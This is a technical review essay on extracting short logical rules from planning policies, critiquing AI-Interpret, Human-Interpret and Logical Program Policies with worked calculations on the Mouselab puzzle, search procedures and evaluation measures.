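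To improve the DSL, Skirzyński and colleagues propose adding predicates, rerunning the method, comparing the output with the manual analysis, and repeating until little is missing. They expect a few rounds to be enough, which is plausible for this puzzle. But the comparison requires the list of strategies from the manual analysis, which took about 120 days, and the reason for using the method is to avoid that work. In a new environment, nobody would have such a list.

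### Getting predicates with less hand work

Researchers have tried to automate different parts of writing the logical language. The systems below mostly train new policies instead of describing existing ones, but a rule extractor could use the same techniques on rollouts.

In the planning puzzle, a computer can check directly whether a node is open, but if a policy acts on images, something first has to turn pixels into symbols. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAIL, which learns to play Atari games from recordings of human players. A neural network takes in the image and outputs a probability for each *atom*, which is a predicate applied to particular objects, such as `close(player, enemy)`. The labels for training this network come from OCAtari, a tool that extracts the objects from Atari games. GRAIL then learns a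 weight for each rule in a prepared set.

GRAIL also uses records of where the players looked. A second network predicts how a player's gaze is spread over the image, and the system multiplies the probability of each atom by a score for the objects in it. If 30 percent of the gaze falls on the player's figure and 50 percent on the enemy, the score for an atom involving both is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and a probability of 0.9 drops to 0.585. Because the score is never above 1, the multiplication can only lower a probability, although Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as raising the probability of atoms whose objects attract attention and lowering the others. The result depends on both whether the atom is true and whether a person would have looked at its objects, so a reader of the rules can't interpret it as just the probability that the atom is true.

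The printed training loss for the atom detector, −(1/n) Σ yᵢ log vᵢ, also needs a correction. Here n is the number of atoms, yᵢ is 1 if atom i is true and 0 if not, and vᵢ is the network's estimate. False atoms contribute nothing to this sum, so a network that outputs 1 for every atom has a loss of zero. The usual formula adds (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − vᵢ) inside the sum, which penalises false alarms. Even a well-trained detector makes mistakes, and a readable rule is then applied to a wrong symbol.

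A concept detector decides when a given predicate is true but doesn't create new predicates. In inductive logic programming, a field that derives logical rules from examples, a program can *invent* predicates by defining them in terms of existing ones. In library learning, a closely related approach, a program solves many small tasks, finds code that recurs in the solutions, and adds it to the language as new functions. The best-known system of this type, *DreamCoder* (2020), alternates between solving tasks, extracting such functions, and training a neural network to guide the search. Removing either the extraction step or the neural network made it perform worse.

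In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) trained agents on a maze and on small versions of Asterix and Space Invaders. They cut the agents' rollouts into short pieces and searched for programs that reproduce each piece exactly. The programs were first written in a very basic language that could look up the object in a grid cell, compare two objects, combine conditions, and choose an action. The search began with pieces of three steps and moved on to longer ones once the programs found could imitate at least 10 percent of the data.

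DreamCoder extracted 17 functions for the maze, 4 for Asterix and 15 for Space Invaders. A variant called LibT5, which uses a language model to write the programs, extracted 27, 8 and 23. The larger libraries did not help, and in Asterix and Space Invaders LibT5 did worse than the same language model without a library. Its Space Invaders programs used library functions even where the original primitives would have been simpler, and many of its maze functions were near-duplicates. None of the methods could imitate pieces of a rollout longer than about 50 steps, while full rollouts ran up to 1,000.

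Learned functions can help rule extraction by shortening rules. If a rule needs six predicates and the size limit is five, replacing two of them with one learned function makes the rule fit. But the function only abbreviates the old predicates, so it can't distinguish two clicks that have the same truth values under them. The functions also have labels such as `f5`, and a person has to work out what each one means before it can appear in an instruction.

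Language models can supply names and definitions together. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets people without technical training teach a simulated racing car. A user gives an instruction such as "slow down before turns". A language model then lists the relevant quantities, describes a driving policy in a paragraph of English, and writes the program. It might define the average sideways offset of the road ahead and compute the steering from that offset and the car's heading. These quantities are numbers rather than true-or-false tests, but they play the same role as predicates. The system then adjusts the program's numerical weights to fit the user's driving.

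In a study with 34 participants, 29 of whom had little or no experience in developing AI, this method produced more robust policies than a standard neural network trained on demonstrations alone. The two groups differed both in whether they could give instructions and in the type of policy, so the study can't show how much the language model's choice of quantities contributed. The English description can also mislead as an explanation of the policy, because the language model writes it before the weights are fitted. If fitting reduces a quantity's weight to almost nothing, the description will still mention that quantity.

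None of these systems removes the human contribution:

| Approach | What the system produces | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mouselab DSL | Combinations of predicates | All 41 predicates, the grammar, and an English phrase for each predicate |
| GRAIL | Probabilities for atoms, and weights for rules | The list of atoms, the rules themselves, recorded play, and gaze data |
| Library learning | New functions built from old ones | The starting primitives, a trained agent to imitate, and an interpretation of each function |
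| InterPReT | Intermediate quantities, program structure, and weights | Instructions, demonstrations, the decision when to stop, and the input features |

The missing predicate for two 24s in a row is a good test of what each approach could add. GRAIL could not have supplied it, because it only estimates atoms from a fixed list. A library learner could have built it only if its primitives could compare values and refer to earlier clicks. A language model could plausibly suggest it from a description of the puzzle, or a participant could mention it when asked how they decided to stop. None of these papers tried to recover a strategy that an existing vocabulary had missed. Adding suggestions freely would enlarge the DSL, which would slow the search and let more rules fit by chance.

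## Finding a short formula that imitates the rollouts

There are about 480 billion ways to pick three predicates from the 14,206 in the puzzle's vocabulary, so a program can't try every short formula. Logical Program Policies (LPP), the method by Silver and colleagues, goes through the predicates one at a time and uses a fast decision-tree learner to combine them. AI-Interpret uses LPP as a subroutine and adds an outer search, which sets demonstrations aside until a short formula can cover the rest.

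### From rows of truth values to a formula

LPP treats imitation as a classification task. Its input is a list of state-action pairs, each with a label (chosen or rejected) and a row of ones and zeros showing which predicates are true of it. The table below lists such pairs for the short rollout from the first section, in which a policy opens end nodes showing −24, 24 and 48 and then stops. It includes three predicates and only some of the rejected clicks.

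| Row | Values showing | Click | `is_observed` | `is_leaf` | `is_max_observed` | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a hidden end node | 0 | 1 | 0 | chosen |
| 2 | none | a level-1 node | 0 | 0 | 0 | rejected |
| 3 | −24 | a hidden end node | 0 | 1 | 0 | chosen |
| 4 | −24 | the open end node again | 1 | 1 | 0 | rejected |
| 5 | −24 | a level-2 node | 0 | 0 | 0 | rejected |
| 6 | −24, 24 | a hidden end node | 0 | 1 | 0 | chosen |
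| 7 | −24, 24, 48 | a hidden end node | 0 | 1 | 1 | rejected |
| 8 | −24, 24, 48 | a level-1 node | 0 | 0 | 1 | rejected |

The decision to stop appears only indirectly, in rows 7 and 8. The policy stopped instead of making either of these clicks, so both count as rejected.

A decision tree sorts the rows by testing one predicate after another. To choose the first test, the learner measures how mixed each group is. A common measure is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of chosen clicks in the group. It is 0 for a group with only one label and 0.5 for an even mix. For all eight rows together it is 0.47. Splitting on `is_leaf` lowers the average over the two resulting groups to 0.30, compared with 0.375 for `is_max_observed` and 0.43 for `is_observed`, so the tree starts with `is_leaf`.

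The "no" side now holds rows 2, 5 and 8, all rejected, and needs no further test. The "yes" side holds the three chosen clicks along with rows 4 and 7. `is_observed` would remove row 4 and `is_max_observed` would remove row 7. The two tests score equally well, so the learner picks one at random and uses the other afterwards:

```
is_leaf?
  no  → reject
  yes → is_observed?
          yes → reject
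          no  → is_max_observed?
                  yes → reject
                  no  → accept
```

Joining the answers on the path to "accept" with AND gives `is_leaf and not(is_observed) and not(is_max_observed)`, which is the opening rule of the first section with its conditions in a different order. If a tree has several paths to "accept", each path gives one such conjunction. Joining these with OR gives the full rule, so the result is always a DNF formula.

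The learner is *greedy*, meaning that it picks the best next test without looking further ahead. It can choose badly when two predicates are informative only in combination. Suppose a policy opens end nodes until one is positive and then switches to the inner nodes, and the demonstrations cover both phases equally. Knowing only that a node is an end node doesn't help predict whether the policy will open it, and neither does knowing only that a positive value is showing. The learner may then start with an irrelevant predicate that happens to fit slightly better, and there is usually such a predicate among the thousands available.

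### Ranking the candidates

A single tree yields only one candidate, so LPP fits many. It starts with the predicates that are most probable under the grammar, adds the next most probable at each step, and fits five trees per step with different random seeds. Suppose `is_leaf` comes late in this order. Until it is added, rows 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 have identical predicate values. Three of them are chosen and two rejected, so the tree accepts all five by majority. The resulting candidate is `not(is_observed) and not(is_max_observed)`, which means "open any hidden node until a 48 is showing".

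LPP compares candidates by their posterior probability, which is proportional to a prior times a likelihood:

p(π | D) ∝ p(π) · p(D | π)

p(π) ∝ Π p(fᵢⱼ)

p(D | π) ∝ Π π(a | s)

The prior is the product of the grammar's probabilities for the predicates in the formula, so every extra predicate lowers it, and a complicated predicate lowers it more than a simple one. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the rule-induced policy gives to the demonstrated actions.

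In the example, the three-predicate rule leaves six end nodes to choose from, then five, then four, and then only the option to stop. Its likelihood is 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/120. The two-predicate rule leaves twelve nodes, then eleven, then ten, and its likelihood is 1/12 × 1/11 × 1/10 × 1 = 1/1,320. The longer rule's likelihood is therefore 11 times higher. But if the grammar gives `is_leaf` a probability of 1/50, the shorter rule's prior is 50 times higher, so its posterior is still about 4.5 times higher. A second rollout of the same length raises the longer rule's likelihood advantage to 121, which makes it the more probable rule.

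The final factor is 1 because, by convention in the planning puzzle, the policy stops when its formula accepts no click. In the grid games that Silver and colleagues studied, a policy whose formula accepts nothing instead picks at random from all actions.

Besides keeping formulas simple, the prior helps the policy win on new boards in some games. When Silver and colleagues replaced it with a uniform prior, the share of new boards won fell from 100 to 44 percent in a simplified chess ending and from 100 to 78 percent in a chase game. The other four games were unaffected. Using a tree learner to combine the predicates mattered even more. For the matchstick game Nim, LPP found a winning policy after trying fewer than 100 predicates, in about a second on a laptop. A program that enumerated whole policies from the same language found none in six hours. The paper estimates that it would have needed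 to try more than 13 billion policies.

### Why the result is often unreadable

LPP was a method for learning to play, and the policies it produces can be long. With all the training games, its most probable policy used 11 predicates for Nim and 97 for the chase game. The final player is a weighted vote among the 25 most probable formulas, which performs slightly better than the best one alone.

The formulas also contain unnecessary predicates. Silver and colleagues found predicates in one of their rules that lower its prior without improving its fit, which they attribute to the greedy tree learner. *Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2022) gives a rule for picking up fruit that has the same fault. The rule tests whether the action is "pick up", then checks that it is not a move east, west or south,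 which must already be true. Pruning would remove such predicates, but a formula with 97 predicates would probably still be too long to follow.

### When one demonstration rules out every formula

The likelihood is a product, so a single rejected demonstration reduces it to zero, and more data makes the search harder. If a short formula covers any given rollout with 95 percent probability, it covers every rollout in a sample of 8 about 66 percent of the time, in a sample of 64 about 4 percent of the time, and in a sample of 128 almost never. LPP's failures with larger samples on the constant-variance puzzle follow this pattern.

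The same thing happened when the interpreted policy was a neural network. Eberhardinger and colleagues trained two agents on Level-based Foraging, a game in which agents move around a grid collecting fruit and sometimes have to cooperate to pick one up. They fitted LPP formulas to what the agents did. Fifty demonstrations gave the best programs and fifteen were almost enough, but with too many, the method found no program.

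They had already made the task easier in two ways. They counted an action as wrong only if it took the agent further from the fruit. They also replaced the likelihood with the logarithm of a program's average reward over 100 runs and gave the prior a weight of only 0.1. A program can then rank highly without matching the network's choices, as long as it collects fruit. On the 5×5 grid that supplied the demonstrations, the programs scored 0.82 on average and the network 0.98. The method still relied on a vote among 25 formulas, because hardly any single formula captured the whole state space.

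One way to soften the product is to allow for mistakes. Silver and colleagues tried assuming that the demonstrator follows the policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts at random. Each factor in the likelihood becomes

(1 − ε) · π(a | s) + ε / |A|

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With ε = 0.01 and thirteen actions, an action that the formula rejects now has a probability of about 0.0008, so a formula can survive a few misses if it fits well otherwise.

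To test this, they corrupted a fifth of the moves in their Nim demonstrations. With ε = 0, LPP found no consistent policy within its search budget. With a large ε, it chose overly simple policies and treated the moves they didn't explain as noise. A very small ε worked best throughout, even though the true error rate was 20 percent. They concluded that the main benefit of a nonzero ε is that it keeps candidates that nearly match the demonstrations.

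A drawback of using the noise model to explain a policy is that it counts any action a short formula can't cover as an accident. An optimal policy for the planning puzzle makes no mistakes, so there is a reason for every such action. The misses might all occur in the same situation, but the noise model wouldn't show that.

### How AI-Interpret chooses what to explain

AI-Interpret removes demonstrations instead of explaining them as errors. Its target amounts to the following problem. Given demonstrations D from an interpreted policy π, find a formula h and the largest subset D′ of D such that

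- h accepts every demonstration in D′,
- the size of h is at most d,
- J(π_h) ≥ α · J(π),

where π_h is the policy that h induces and J is the expected return. The share |D′| / |D| is the rule's support.

No program can solve this by trying every subset. Sixty-four rollouts of the opening rule contain about 270 demonstrations, which have more than 10⁸⁰ subsets. AI-Interpret therefore removes demonstrations in groups, and only when it has to:

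1. *Describe.* Turn each demonstration into its row of truth values.
2. *Cluster.* Group similar rows by hierarchical clustering. This starts with every row in a cluster of its own and keeps merging the two closest clusters. Two demonstrations end up together if most predicates have the same value for both.
3. *Value the clusters.* A cluster has a high value if it is large and if LPP can find a probable formula for it on its own.
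4. *Fit.* Run LPP on all the clusters that remain, first for formulas of size 1, then size 2, and so on up to the limit d.
5. *Check.* Estimate each candidate's return by running it, and discard every candidate below the required share α of the interpreted policy's return.
6. *Choose.* Among the candidates left, find the highest return, and pick the smallest formula whose return is within a tolerance δ of it.
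7. *Remove.* If no candidate passed the check, delete the cluster with the lowest value and go back to step 4.

For the puzzle, Skirzyński and colleagues set the size limit d to 5, the required share α (the "aspiration value") to 0.7, and the tolerance δ to 0.025. In the increasing-variance version, the optimal policy earns 39.97 points, so a rule must earn at least 28 points, and AI-Interpret accepts a shorter rule if it earns at most one point less than the best one. Suppose that formulas of sizes 1 to 5 earn 55, 89, 91, 91 and 90 percent of the optimal return. The formula of size 1 falls below the required 70 percent. The best formulas earn 91 percent, so any formula above 88.5 percent is within the tolerance, and AI-Interpret returns the shortest of these, which has size 2.

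The procedure stops at the first success, so a lower aspiration value tends to produce rules with more support and less return, while a higher one forces it to keep deleting clusters. It deletes them in order of value, starting with the lowest, whether or not they caused the failure. If the third-lowest cluster contains the demonstrations that no short formula can cover, the procedure first deletes two harmless clusters and never restores them. The support can then be lower than if it had deleted only the third.

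The aspiration value also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In the puzzle, stopping immediately earns zero on average, so 70 percent of the optimal return means 70 percent of what planning can gain. If every route gave an extra 100 points, the best decisions would stay the same, but the empty strategy, which never looks at anything, would earn 100 of a possible 139.97 points, or 71 percent, and so would pass. Subtracting the return of a baseline policy first would avoid this problem in a new environment.

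### Does the selection matter?

Skirzyński and colleagues compared AI-Interpret with two simpler methods on 12 benchmark problems, running each method ten times per problem. One simpler method was LPP with all the demonstrations. The other removed demonstrations at random, to test whether having fewer of them is enough.

| Method | Runs that found a formula | Mean return, as a share of the interpreted policy's |
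|---|---|---|
| AI-Interpret | 120 of 120 | 87.3% |
| Random removal | 40 of 120 | 31.1% |
| LPP alone | 26 of 120 | 19.5% |

Having fewer demonstrations explains little of the improvement. Random removal succeeded in 14 more runs than LPP alone, and choosing which demonstrations to remove added another 80. This makes sense if the troublesome demonstrations are rare but spread over many rollouts. Deleting a random third of the data leaves two-thirds of the troublesome demonstrations, and one is enough to rule out a formula.

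The low average returns probably include each failed run as a zero. If so, the 26 formulas that LPP found earned about 90 percent of the interpreted policy's return, and the 40 from random removal earned about 93 percent. Both figures are higher than AI-Interpret's 87.3 percent, but the simpler methods presumably succeeded on the easier problems, so their formulas aren't necessarily better. AI-Interpret found a formula every time, but the benchmark provides no evidence that its formulas are better when the other methods also find one.

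When LPP fails, the researcher at least learns that the search found no short formula for the whole policy. With AI-Interpret, the only sign of this difficulty is lower support.

### The three published rules

For the three versions of the puzzle, Skirzyński and colleagues turned AI-Interpret's formulas into flowcharts. In points per round, the rules compare with the optimal policies as follows:

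| Version | Rule | Optimal policy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing variance | 39.17 | 39.97 | 98% |
| Decreasing variance | 28.47 | 30.14 | 94% |
| Constant variance | 7.03 | 9.33 | 75% |

The decreasing-variance version places the large rewards next to the start. Its rule earns almost exactly what a player would get by opening all three level-1 nodes and then stopping. That player would average 28.5 points, which is 31.5 from the best of the three nodes minus 3 for the clicks. A player who stops as soon as they find a 48 would make 0.69 fewer clicks per round on average and earn 29.19.

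That improvement is smaller than the tolerance of 0.75 points (2.5 percent of 30.14), so if AI-Interpret found both rules, it would choose the shorter one, which has no stopping condition. That is a good choice for someone who has to memorise the rule, but someone who wants to know what the optimal policy does would not learn that it usually stops searching level 1 when it finds a 48.

The rule for increasing variance probably involves a similar trade-off. Its flowchart sends the player to the highest level among the unobserved nodes, which takes one predicate, while the opening rule needs two ("hidden" and "end node"). The two differ in the 18 percent of rounds in which no end node shows a 48. In those rounds the opening rule stops, while the flowchart sends the player on to the lower levels, where further clicks cost more points than they gain. The opening rule earns a calculated 39.68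 points, half a point more than the flowchart, which is again within the tolerance.

In the constant-variance version, the rule loses a quarter of the return and exceeds the threshold of 6.53 points by only half a point. All the levels matter equally in this version, so the best next click depends on the running totals of several paths, which is hard to express with only five predicates. The size limit reduces the return only slightly when one level dominates.

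### Is a rule with 59 percent support a description?

Across the benchmark runs, AI-Interpret's formulas had an average support of 59 percent, so the algorithm set aside about two in five demonstrations. The finished formula may still accept many of these, especially if the algorithm removed harmless clusters before reaching the one that caused the problem. A support of 59 percent therefore doesn't mean that the rules misdescribe the policy 41 percent of the time.

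High support also does not guarantee a close match. A formula supports a demonstration if it accepts the chosen action, but it may accept many other actions too. The formula "Open any hidden node until a 48 is showing" accepts every click in the worked example, but a player following it would start with an end node only half the time.

The most important question is which demonstrations are missing. AI-Interpret removes clusters of similar situations, so the missing demonstrations are likely to be a particular kind of decision rather than a random sample. Under the opening rule, a round averages 3.3 clicks and one decision to stop, so stopping makes up 23 percent of the demonstrations. If AI-Interpret removed every decision to stop, the remaining 77 percent would fit the rule from the previous section that opens every end node and never stops early.

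Skirzyński and colleagues defend the approach on the grounds that they developed AI-Interpret to help design decision aids. A person can't use a complete description of a policy with millions of belief states, so a rule that is short enough to follow and earns most of the return is more useful than an exact one.

This argument is convincing for decision aids. A doctor loses little if a checklist ignores situations that hardly affect the outcome, and the check on return catches most omissions that do affect it. The argument doesn't apply to prediction or explanation, where a high return is not enough. It is weakest for Human-Interpret, which uses AI-Interpret to describe how people plan. If a common habit lowers people's scores, a rule that omits the habit may score higher than they do, so the omission would make the rule less accurate about them but more likely to pass the check.

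The clusters that AI-Interpret deleted are known, so a researcher who wants a description could test the finished formula on them in almost no time. The deleted demonstrations that the formula accepts could be added back to the support. Those it rejects are exceptions to the rule, and because they are already clustered, a person could look at a few from each cluster to see whether the rule is missing a detail or a large part of the strategy.

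## Checking the formula by running it

To find out what a formula earns and how closely it follows the interpreted policy, a researcher plays the puzzle with its rule-induced policy. If h(s, a) is 1 for an action that the formula accepts and 0 for one that it rejects, the uniform choice among accepted actions is

π_h(a | s) = h(s, a) / Σₐ′ h(s, a′)

In the planning puzzle, one rollout goes like this:

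1. The program draws the twelve hidden rewards.
2. It evaluates the formula for every possible click.
3. If the formula accepts any clicks, the program picks one of them at random, charges 1 point, reveals the node, and returns to step 2.
4. If the formula accepts no click, the program ends the search and adds the expected value of the best path.

The average return over many rollouts is an estimate of J(π_h), the expected return of the rule.

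A reported return depends on both the formula and the convention in step 4. For grid games, Silver and colleagues took a random action whenever the formula accepted none. With that convention, the opening rule would make about 4.4 needless clicks per round before picking "stop" by chance.

### What the opening rule earns

The opening rule is simple enough to work out without any rollouts. It makes another click only if none of the earlier ones showed a 48, and each end node fails to show a 48 with probability 3/4. The expected number of clicks is therefore

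1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + … + (3/4)⁵ = 3.29

The rule stops early only when it has found the highest possible value, so the best end node it finds is always as good as the best of all six. The six end nodes have 4⁶ = 4,096 equally likely combinations of values. Of these, 3⁶ = 729 contain no 48, and 2⁶ = 64 contain neither a 48 nor a 24.

| Best end node | Combinations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3,367 | 82.2% |
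| 24 | 665 | 16.2% |
| −24 | 63 | 1.5% |
| −48 | 1 | 0.02% |

The best end node averages 42.97. The other two nodes on the path are still hidden and average zero, so the expected return is 42.97 − 3.29 = 39.68 points.

In the AI-Interpret paper, Skirzyński and colleagues describe their rule for this puzzle in nearly the same words: inspect the third level until a 48 turns up, then stop. But they report a return of 39.17, half a point less. With their 100,000 rollouts, the standard error is about 0.04 points, so the gap is about twelve standard errors, too large for sampling error to explain.

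The likely explanation is the flowchart's wording, which probably sends the player on to all six inner nodes when no end node shows a 48. This deducts 6 points but raises the average value of the best path from 19.75 to 22.85, for a net loss of 2.90 points. This case occurs in 17.8 percent of rounds, so it lowers the expected return by 0.52 to 39.17, the reported figure.

The benchmark results fit this explanation. With 64 rollouts, AI-Interpret's formula earned 98.01 percent of the optimal return, which is again 39.17 points. With 8 and 128 rollouts, its formulas earned 99.36 and 99.23 percent. The opening rule earns 99.29 percent, within one standard error of both, so in those two cases the algorithm probably found the opening rule or an equivalent one.

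The optimal policy earns another 0.28 points by breaking ties. Suppose all six end nodes are open, and the best value is a 24 that appears in two branches. Opening the level-2 node in one of these branches costs 1 point. The player takes that branch if the node shows 4 or 8 and the other branch if it doesn't, for an average gain of (4 + 8)/4 = 3 points. Adding up the gains from all such ties brings the expected return to 39.97, the reported optimum. The opening rule earns more than 99 percent as much as the optimal policy, but in about 12 percent of rounds the optimal policy makes clicks that the rule never makes.

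### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Most policies are too complicated for an exact calculation, so researchers must use samples. Under the opening rule, a round earns between 42 and 47 points if a 48 turns up, and 18, −30 or −54 if none does. The standard deviation σ is about 13.5 points, and the standard error of an average over L rollouts is σ/√L. AI-Interpret compares two candidate formulas with a tolerance of about one point. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times that of either one.

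| Rollouts per formula | Standard error of one return | Standard error of a difference | Tolerance, in standard errors of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.135 | 0.19 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.043 | 0.06 | 17 |

With 100 rollouts, the formula AI-Interpret returns would often depend on chance. With 10,000 it rarely would, and with 100,000 it would only when the true difference is almost exactly one point.

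One way to get the same precision from fewer rollouts is to count hidden nodes at their average of zero, as the metalevel process does, instead of at the values the spider later collects. Counting the collected values would raise the standard deviation to about 15.2 and require 28 percent more rollouts. For the same reason, Skirzyński and colleagues score people by the expected value of the best path they have uncovered.

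The other is to run both rules on the same boards and have them open the end nodes in the same order. The opening rule and the flowchart then behave identically in 82 percent of rounds, and most of the luck cancels out. Their half-point difference reaches two standard errors after fewer than 150 rollouts of each rule on shared boards, compared with nearly 6,000 on separate boards.

### When is a return close enough?

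AI-Interpret uses the *return ratio*, J(π_h) / J(π), where π is the interpreted policy. Skirzyński and colleagues read the denominator from the optimal policy's table of values, so only the numerator has sampling error.

The paper gives two cutoffs for this ratio. The pseudocode requires at least α, which is 70 percent for the puzzle, but the parameter description subtracts the tolerance, which lowers the cutoff to 67.5 percent. On one benchmark problem, all ten runs returned a formula with an average ratio of 69.8 percent, which suggests that the program used the lower cutoff.

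The ratio works for optimal policies but not for the policies that Human-Interpret fits to people. A player might open only one node next to the start, then take that path if the value is positive and any other path if it is negative. This player earns 0.5 points on average. The opening rule earns 79 times as much, so it would pass as a description of this player at any cutoff up to 79. A player who opens all three nodes next to the start earns −0.375 points, because the clicks cost slightly more than they gain. With this negative denominator, a rule that loses 10 points per round has a ratio of about 27 and passes, while every rule with a positive return fails.

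For this reason, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the ratio in Human-Interpret with a measure they call *divergence*:

div(π_h) = (J(π_h) − J(π)) / J(π_opt)

Here π_opt is the optimal policy for the environment. The researcher therefore has to know the optimal return, or a good approximation of it, even when studying people who plan badly. A formula passes if its divergence is at most 0.2.

As printed, the measure has a sign, and this lets bad rules through. If the interpreted policy follows the opening rule, the formula "never click" has a divergence of (0 − 39.68)/39.97 = −0.99. This is less than 0.2, so the formula passes. The paper's list of parameters describes the limit as a maximum difference, so the intended test is probably

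|J(π_h) − J(π)| ≤ 0.2 × J(π_opt)

Anyone who reimplements the method should use this version and check which one the original program computes.

Even with the absolute value, the limit is loose. A fifth of 39.97 is 8 points per round, so for a policy that follows the opening rule, any rule that earns more than 31.7 points passes. For example, a rule that opens three end nodes and stops, whatever they show, earns 31.9 points even though it ignores the 48s. Human-Interpret estimates returns from 10,000 rollouts, which gives a standard error of about 0.14 points. The limit is nearly sixty times as wide, so more rollouts would not make the test stricter.

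### Different strategies with the same return

A tighter limit would not solve the problem either, because very different strategies can earn almost the same. This is especially common among people who plan badly:

| Strategy | Clicks | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Never click | 0 | 0 |
| Open one node next to the start | 1 | 0.50 |
| Open all three nodes next to the start | 3 | −0.38 |
| Open all six inner nodes | 6 | 0.09 |

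All four returns are within a point of each other, so comparing them can't distinguish someone who never looks ahead from someone who studies half the web. A psychologist would want to make that distinction.

Different good strategies can also earn the same score. Human-Interpret found two versions of the opening rule in the human data. In one, the player opens the end nodes in any order until a 48 turns up. In the other, the player opens both nodes in a sibling pair before moving to the next pair. The six end nodes have independent values with the same distribution, so the order affects neither the number of clicks nor the best value found, and both strategies earn exactly 39.68 points.

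Their clicks are still easy to tell apart. If the first end node doesn't show a 48, a player who goes sibling by sibling always opens that node's sibling next, while a player who chooses at random does so one time in five.

### Agreement in both directions

To detect such differences, a researcher has to compare the choices themselves. Simply counting how often two policies pick the same action doesn't work well when both of them choose at random. If two copies of the any-order strategy choose independently in the same states, they pick the same action only about 46 percent of the time. A better method is to let one policy choose and ask whether the other one could have made that choice. This gives two measures:

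- *Rule judged by policy*: the share of actions in the rule's rollouts that the interpreted policy could also take.
- *Policy judged by rule*: the share of actions in the interpreted policy's rollouts that the formula accepts.

In symbols, let B(s) be the set of actions that the interpreted policy might take in state s. The two measures are

A(rule → policy) = share of pairs (s, a) from rollouts of π_h with a in B(s)

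A(policy → rule) = share of pairs (s, a) from rollouts of π with h(s, a) = 1

They detect opposite faults. Take the any-order strategy as the interpreted policy, and compare it with two imperfect rules:

| Rule | Rule judged by policy | Policy judged by rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open any hidden node until a 48 is showing | 59% | 96% | 77% |
| Open end nodes sibling by sibling until a 48 is showing | 100% | 73% | 86% |

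The rule that allows any hidden node is too broad. It accepts everything the policy does except stopping in rounds where no end node shows a 48, because it still allows clicks on the inner nodes. But when it acts on its own, nearly half of its clicks go to inner nodes. The sibling rule is too narrow. It never does anything the policy couldn't do, but it rejects many of the policy's clicks. It accepts the policy's second click with probability 1/5, and this probability rises by 1/5 with each click until the sixth, which is always accepted because only one end node is left. Most rounds end early, so the lower probabilities count for more. The rule and the policy always agree on when to stop, which brings their overall agreement to 73 percent.

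For Human-Interpret, Skirzyński and colleagues compute both measures from 10,000 rollouts each but publish only their average, the "formula-cluster fit". An average like the 84 percent they obtained on human data could therefore come from a rule that is too broad, too narrow, or slightly wrong in both ways. Publishing the two numbers separately would require no more rollouts and would let readers see which way to correct the rule.

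The two measures also cover different states. The interpreted policy's rollouts contain only situations that the policy reaches, while the rule's rollouts can include others. To judge the rule in those other situations, a researcher needs an interpreted policy that can respond to them, such as a fitted policy, rather than a set of recorded clicks.

Neither measure accounts for how much a disagreement matters. Clicking on the wrong sibling loses no points, whereas stopping after one click can lose more than 20. Agreement and return are most useful together. Low agreement with equal return means that the rule and the policy reach the same result in different ways, while a much lower return despite high agreement means that the few errors lose many points.

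### How well the rule predicts recorded clicks

The measures so far compare the rule with the interpreted policy. When that policy is a model of people, a rule can match it perfectly and still describe the people badly. The only direct test of how well the rule describes them is to compare it with their recorded clicks.

The natural measure is likelihood, the probability that the rule would produce those clicks. Human-Interpret mixes each rule with an error model, so that a single forbidden click doesn't reduce the likelihood to zero. For a click sequence τ with T actions and a set of K rules, the likelihood is

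P(τ | ε) = Σₖ (1/K) Πⱼ [ (1 − εₖ) · πₖ(aⱼ | sⱼ) + εₖ · ρₖ(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The product runs over the actions j = 1, …, T. In each factor, πₖ is uniform over the actions that rule k allows, and ρₖ is uniform over those it forbids. The error rate εₖ is fitted separately for each rule.

Likelihood can distinguish the two search orders that earn the same return. In this example, both rules have an error rate of 10 percent, and a player has opened one end node without finding a 48. Eleven nodes are still hidden, so the player has twelve possible actions, including stopping.

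| Next action | Probability under any order | Probability under sibling by sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Open the sibling | 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Open one particular end node that is not the sibling | 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 1/11 = 0.009 |

Each click on a sibling multiplies the likelihood of the narrower rule relative to the broader one by five, and each click on another end node divides it by twenty. The narrower rule is therefore favored only if people mostly follow it.

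Skirzyński and colleagues also report two simpler scores for recorded clicks. The first is the share of actions that the rule allows (FON). The second, "fit per operation" (FPO), is the average probability that the rule, with its error model, gives to the actions people took, divided by the average probability it would have given if everyone had followed the rule perfectly. An FPO of 0.7 means that the recorded actions were, on average, 70 percent as probable as those of perfect followers.

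A rule that allows every action gets a perfect 1 on both scores, because no action can break it. To expose such rules, Skirzyński and colleagues also compare the average probability per action with that of a policy that chooses at random. The rule that allows everything does no better than that policy. The FPO also penalizes occasional violations only lightly, since it averages probabilities instead of multiplying them. An action with a probability near zero only slightly lowers an average over thousands of actions, but it can bring the likelihood of a whole sequence close to zero.

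### Disagreements that rollouts miss

Perfect agreement in a sample doesn't prove that a rule and a policy are the same. If they disagree in a share q of all rollouts, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n independent rollouts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 rollouts without a disagreement, the limit is 0.03 percent, so the rule and the policy could still differ in up to 3 of every 10,000 rounds. Here n is the number of rollouts. Ten thousand rollouts of the opening rule contain about 43,000 decisions, but a researcher can't use 43,000 as n because decisions within the same round depend on each other.

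Situations this rare occur even in the small puzzle. All six end nodes show −48 in one round out of 4,096, or 0.024 percent. A rule that differs from the policy only in that situation has about a 9 percent chance of matching the policy in all 10,000 rollouts. The 128 rollouts that Human-Interpret uses to fit a formula have a 97 percent chance of not including the situation at all.

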